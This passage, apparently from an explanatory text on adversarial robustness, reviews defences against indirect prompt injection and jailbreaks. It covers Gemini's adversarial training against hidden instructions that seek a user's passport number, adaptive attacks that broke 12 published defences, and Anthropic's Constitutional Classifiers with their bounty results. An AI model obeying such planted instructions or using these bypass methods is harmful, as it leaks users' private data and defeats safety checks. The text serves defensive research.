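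Models trained against GCG also resisted a weaker search method. When the adversarial string came slightly before the end of the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

### Gemini and hidden instructions

A language model that reads a user's e-mail must distinguish the user's instructions from text it should only read, which is much like a classifier's decision. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, a document or a calendar entry, hoping that the model will follow them.

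*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against these attacks. The team generated a wide range of conversations in which Gemini used tools such as e-mail, and ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked. They then produced responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's, and fine-tuned the model on these responses. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

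The first test of the training reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The second test ran the attack methods again with Gemini 2.5 as the target. The attacker tried to obtain a fictional user's passport number, and the table shows how often the best attack from each method succeeded. The training had included the e-mail tool but not the calendar.

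| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop is 47 percentage points, but it varies greatly with the attack method. Beam Search produces odd strings of tokens, which Gemini 2.5 resisted almost completely. TAP and Actor Critic produce ordinary sentences, which are much harder to tell from legitimate text, and TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

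The two versions of Gemini also differ in many ways besides this training, so the table can't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the natural-language attacks more effective, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. They found no noticeable loss of ability from the adversarial training, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard.

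Shi and colleagues recommend adversarial training as one layer among several. When they added a prompt warning Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that case came from the warning. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

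### Fixed lists of attacks

Many published defences for language models have undergone only the easier of Google's two tests. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of these defences with methods tailored to each. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had measured resistance to old or weak attacks, as had happened earlier with image defences.

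Three of the 12 defences fine-tune a model on examples of attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with a standard set of prompt injections and 96% of the time with the new attack. Circuit Breakers failed every time on a standard set of harmful requests, and StruQ failed in every case the team tried.

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to how the defences chose their training examples. Training on a fixed list of attacks, or on weak ones, teaches a model to resist those attacks, but new attacks can still succeed. They argue that only searching for attacks inside the training loop, as PGD training does for images, has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covers.

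Searching for adversarial inputs during training isn't enough if the search is too weak or too narrow. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, trained its detector with a min-max objective, and Nasr and colleagues still got past it in every case. An attacker who can use any wording has many options that a search during training will miss.

Four of the defences were separate classifiers that check text for attacks before or after the main model processes it. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker in these tests could see the classifier's confidence score, which a company can hide. Nasr and colleagues still consider such classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

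### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard the language model Claude against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get information the model should refuse to give. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, such as chemical weapons. Someone without expertise would need detailed, correct answers to many questions to make such a weapon. If a method gets a full answer 60% of the time, it would get all the answers for a ten-step task only 0.6% of the time, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker can't fill the gaps elsewhere.

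The training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then varies these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

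This resembles noise augmentation more than PGD training, because the variations come from a list of transformations and known techniques, not from a search for the current classifier's mistakes. They are, however, much more realistic than random noise.

One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it at any token. The second has to judge whether the whole answer will be harmful from the part written so far. If *z<sub>t</sub>* is its raw score after token *t*, and σ converts a score into a probability, training uses

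*p<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − ω) σ(*z<sub>t</sub>*) + ω max<sub>*s* ≤ *t*</sub> σ(*z<sub>s</sub>*)

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. The first term gives every token its own correction, which keeps early training stable. The second term is the highest probability so far, which matters most in use because one high score stops the answer.

### Two systems and two sets of results

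Sharma and colleagues had people try to jailbreak an early version. They invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants knew how the system was built and had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400.

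None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine met that standard on more than six questions. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five. The best reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to cover many of the expected points.

An ordinary programming error made one report seem completely successful. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

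This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. The better-known figures come from a later version, built to block information about chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. But people had not attacked this later version, so the paper did not show that one system was both practical and resistant to thousands of hours of human attack.

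### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness in the earlier design, which used two classifiers. An answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question, and a question can look harmless until the answer begins. The paper replaced the two with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. The new classifier was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

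To reduce compute, a classifier that uses little of it checks everything first and passes whatever looks suspicious to a more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection.

In the final system, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. In an example with other models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

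Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same polite sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm on that sentence, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore weighted the loss at each token by

*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*z̄<sub>t</sub>*/τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z̄<sub>s</sub>*/τ)

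where *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate. If a conversation had only two such scores, −4 and 3, the second would get 99.9% of the weight. The probe can then give the polite opening a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy one.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The team paid people to try to make each design answer eight forbidden questions. The team counted a serious breach when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

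| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Serious breaches | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to running Claude itself. The refusal rate comes from real traffic in December 2025. It includes any correct refusals, so the false refusal rate is at most 0.05%.

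People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. The low breach rate is based on a single breach, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

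The bounty results probably also understate what the best attackers can do. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using considerable effort and automated tools.
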